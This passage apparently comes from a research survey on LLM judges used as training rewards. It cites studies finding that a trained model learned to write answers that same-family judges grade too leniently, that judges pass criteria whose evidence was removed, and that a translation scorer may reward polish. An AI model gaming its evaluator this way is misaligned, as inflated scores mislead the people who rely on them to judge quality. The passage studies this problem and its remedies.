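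These checks all use answers that no model had optimised against the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a judge from the same model family as the one that supplied the training reward with a judge from another company. Of the physician criteria that the other company's judge marked as failed, the same-family judge passed about a quarter before training and nearly half after. The model seems to have learned to write answers that judges from this family grade too leniently. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the same problem by regrading answers every 20 training steps with a stronger judge and counting the criteria that only the training judge considers met. As a remedy, it proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training.

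Some of the undeserved credit comes from judging errors unrelated to severity. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges can still mark a criterion as met after the researchers have deleted the evidence it requires. When the criterion is essential, the most serious kind of omission then goes unpenalized.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes an automatic translation scorer that adds up the severities a language model assigns to errors. When the paper was written, there were no human ratings to check the scorer against, and its rankings give some reason to doubt it. Machine translations that people had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3 across language pairs, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3, behind several AI systems. The developers suggest that the scorer may reward polish, or that it may penalise the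 freer wording people choose when they start from scratch. If the second explanation is right, a translation model trained on these scores would learn to stay close to the wording of the source, because the scorer would be counting good translators' choices as errors.
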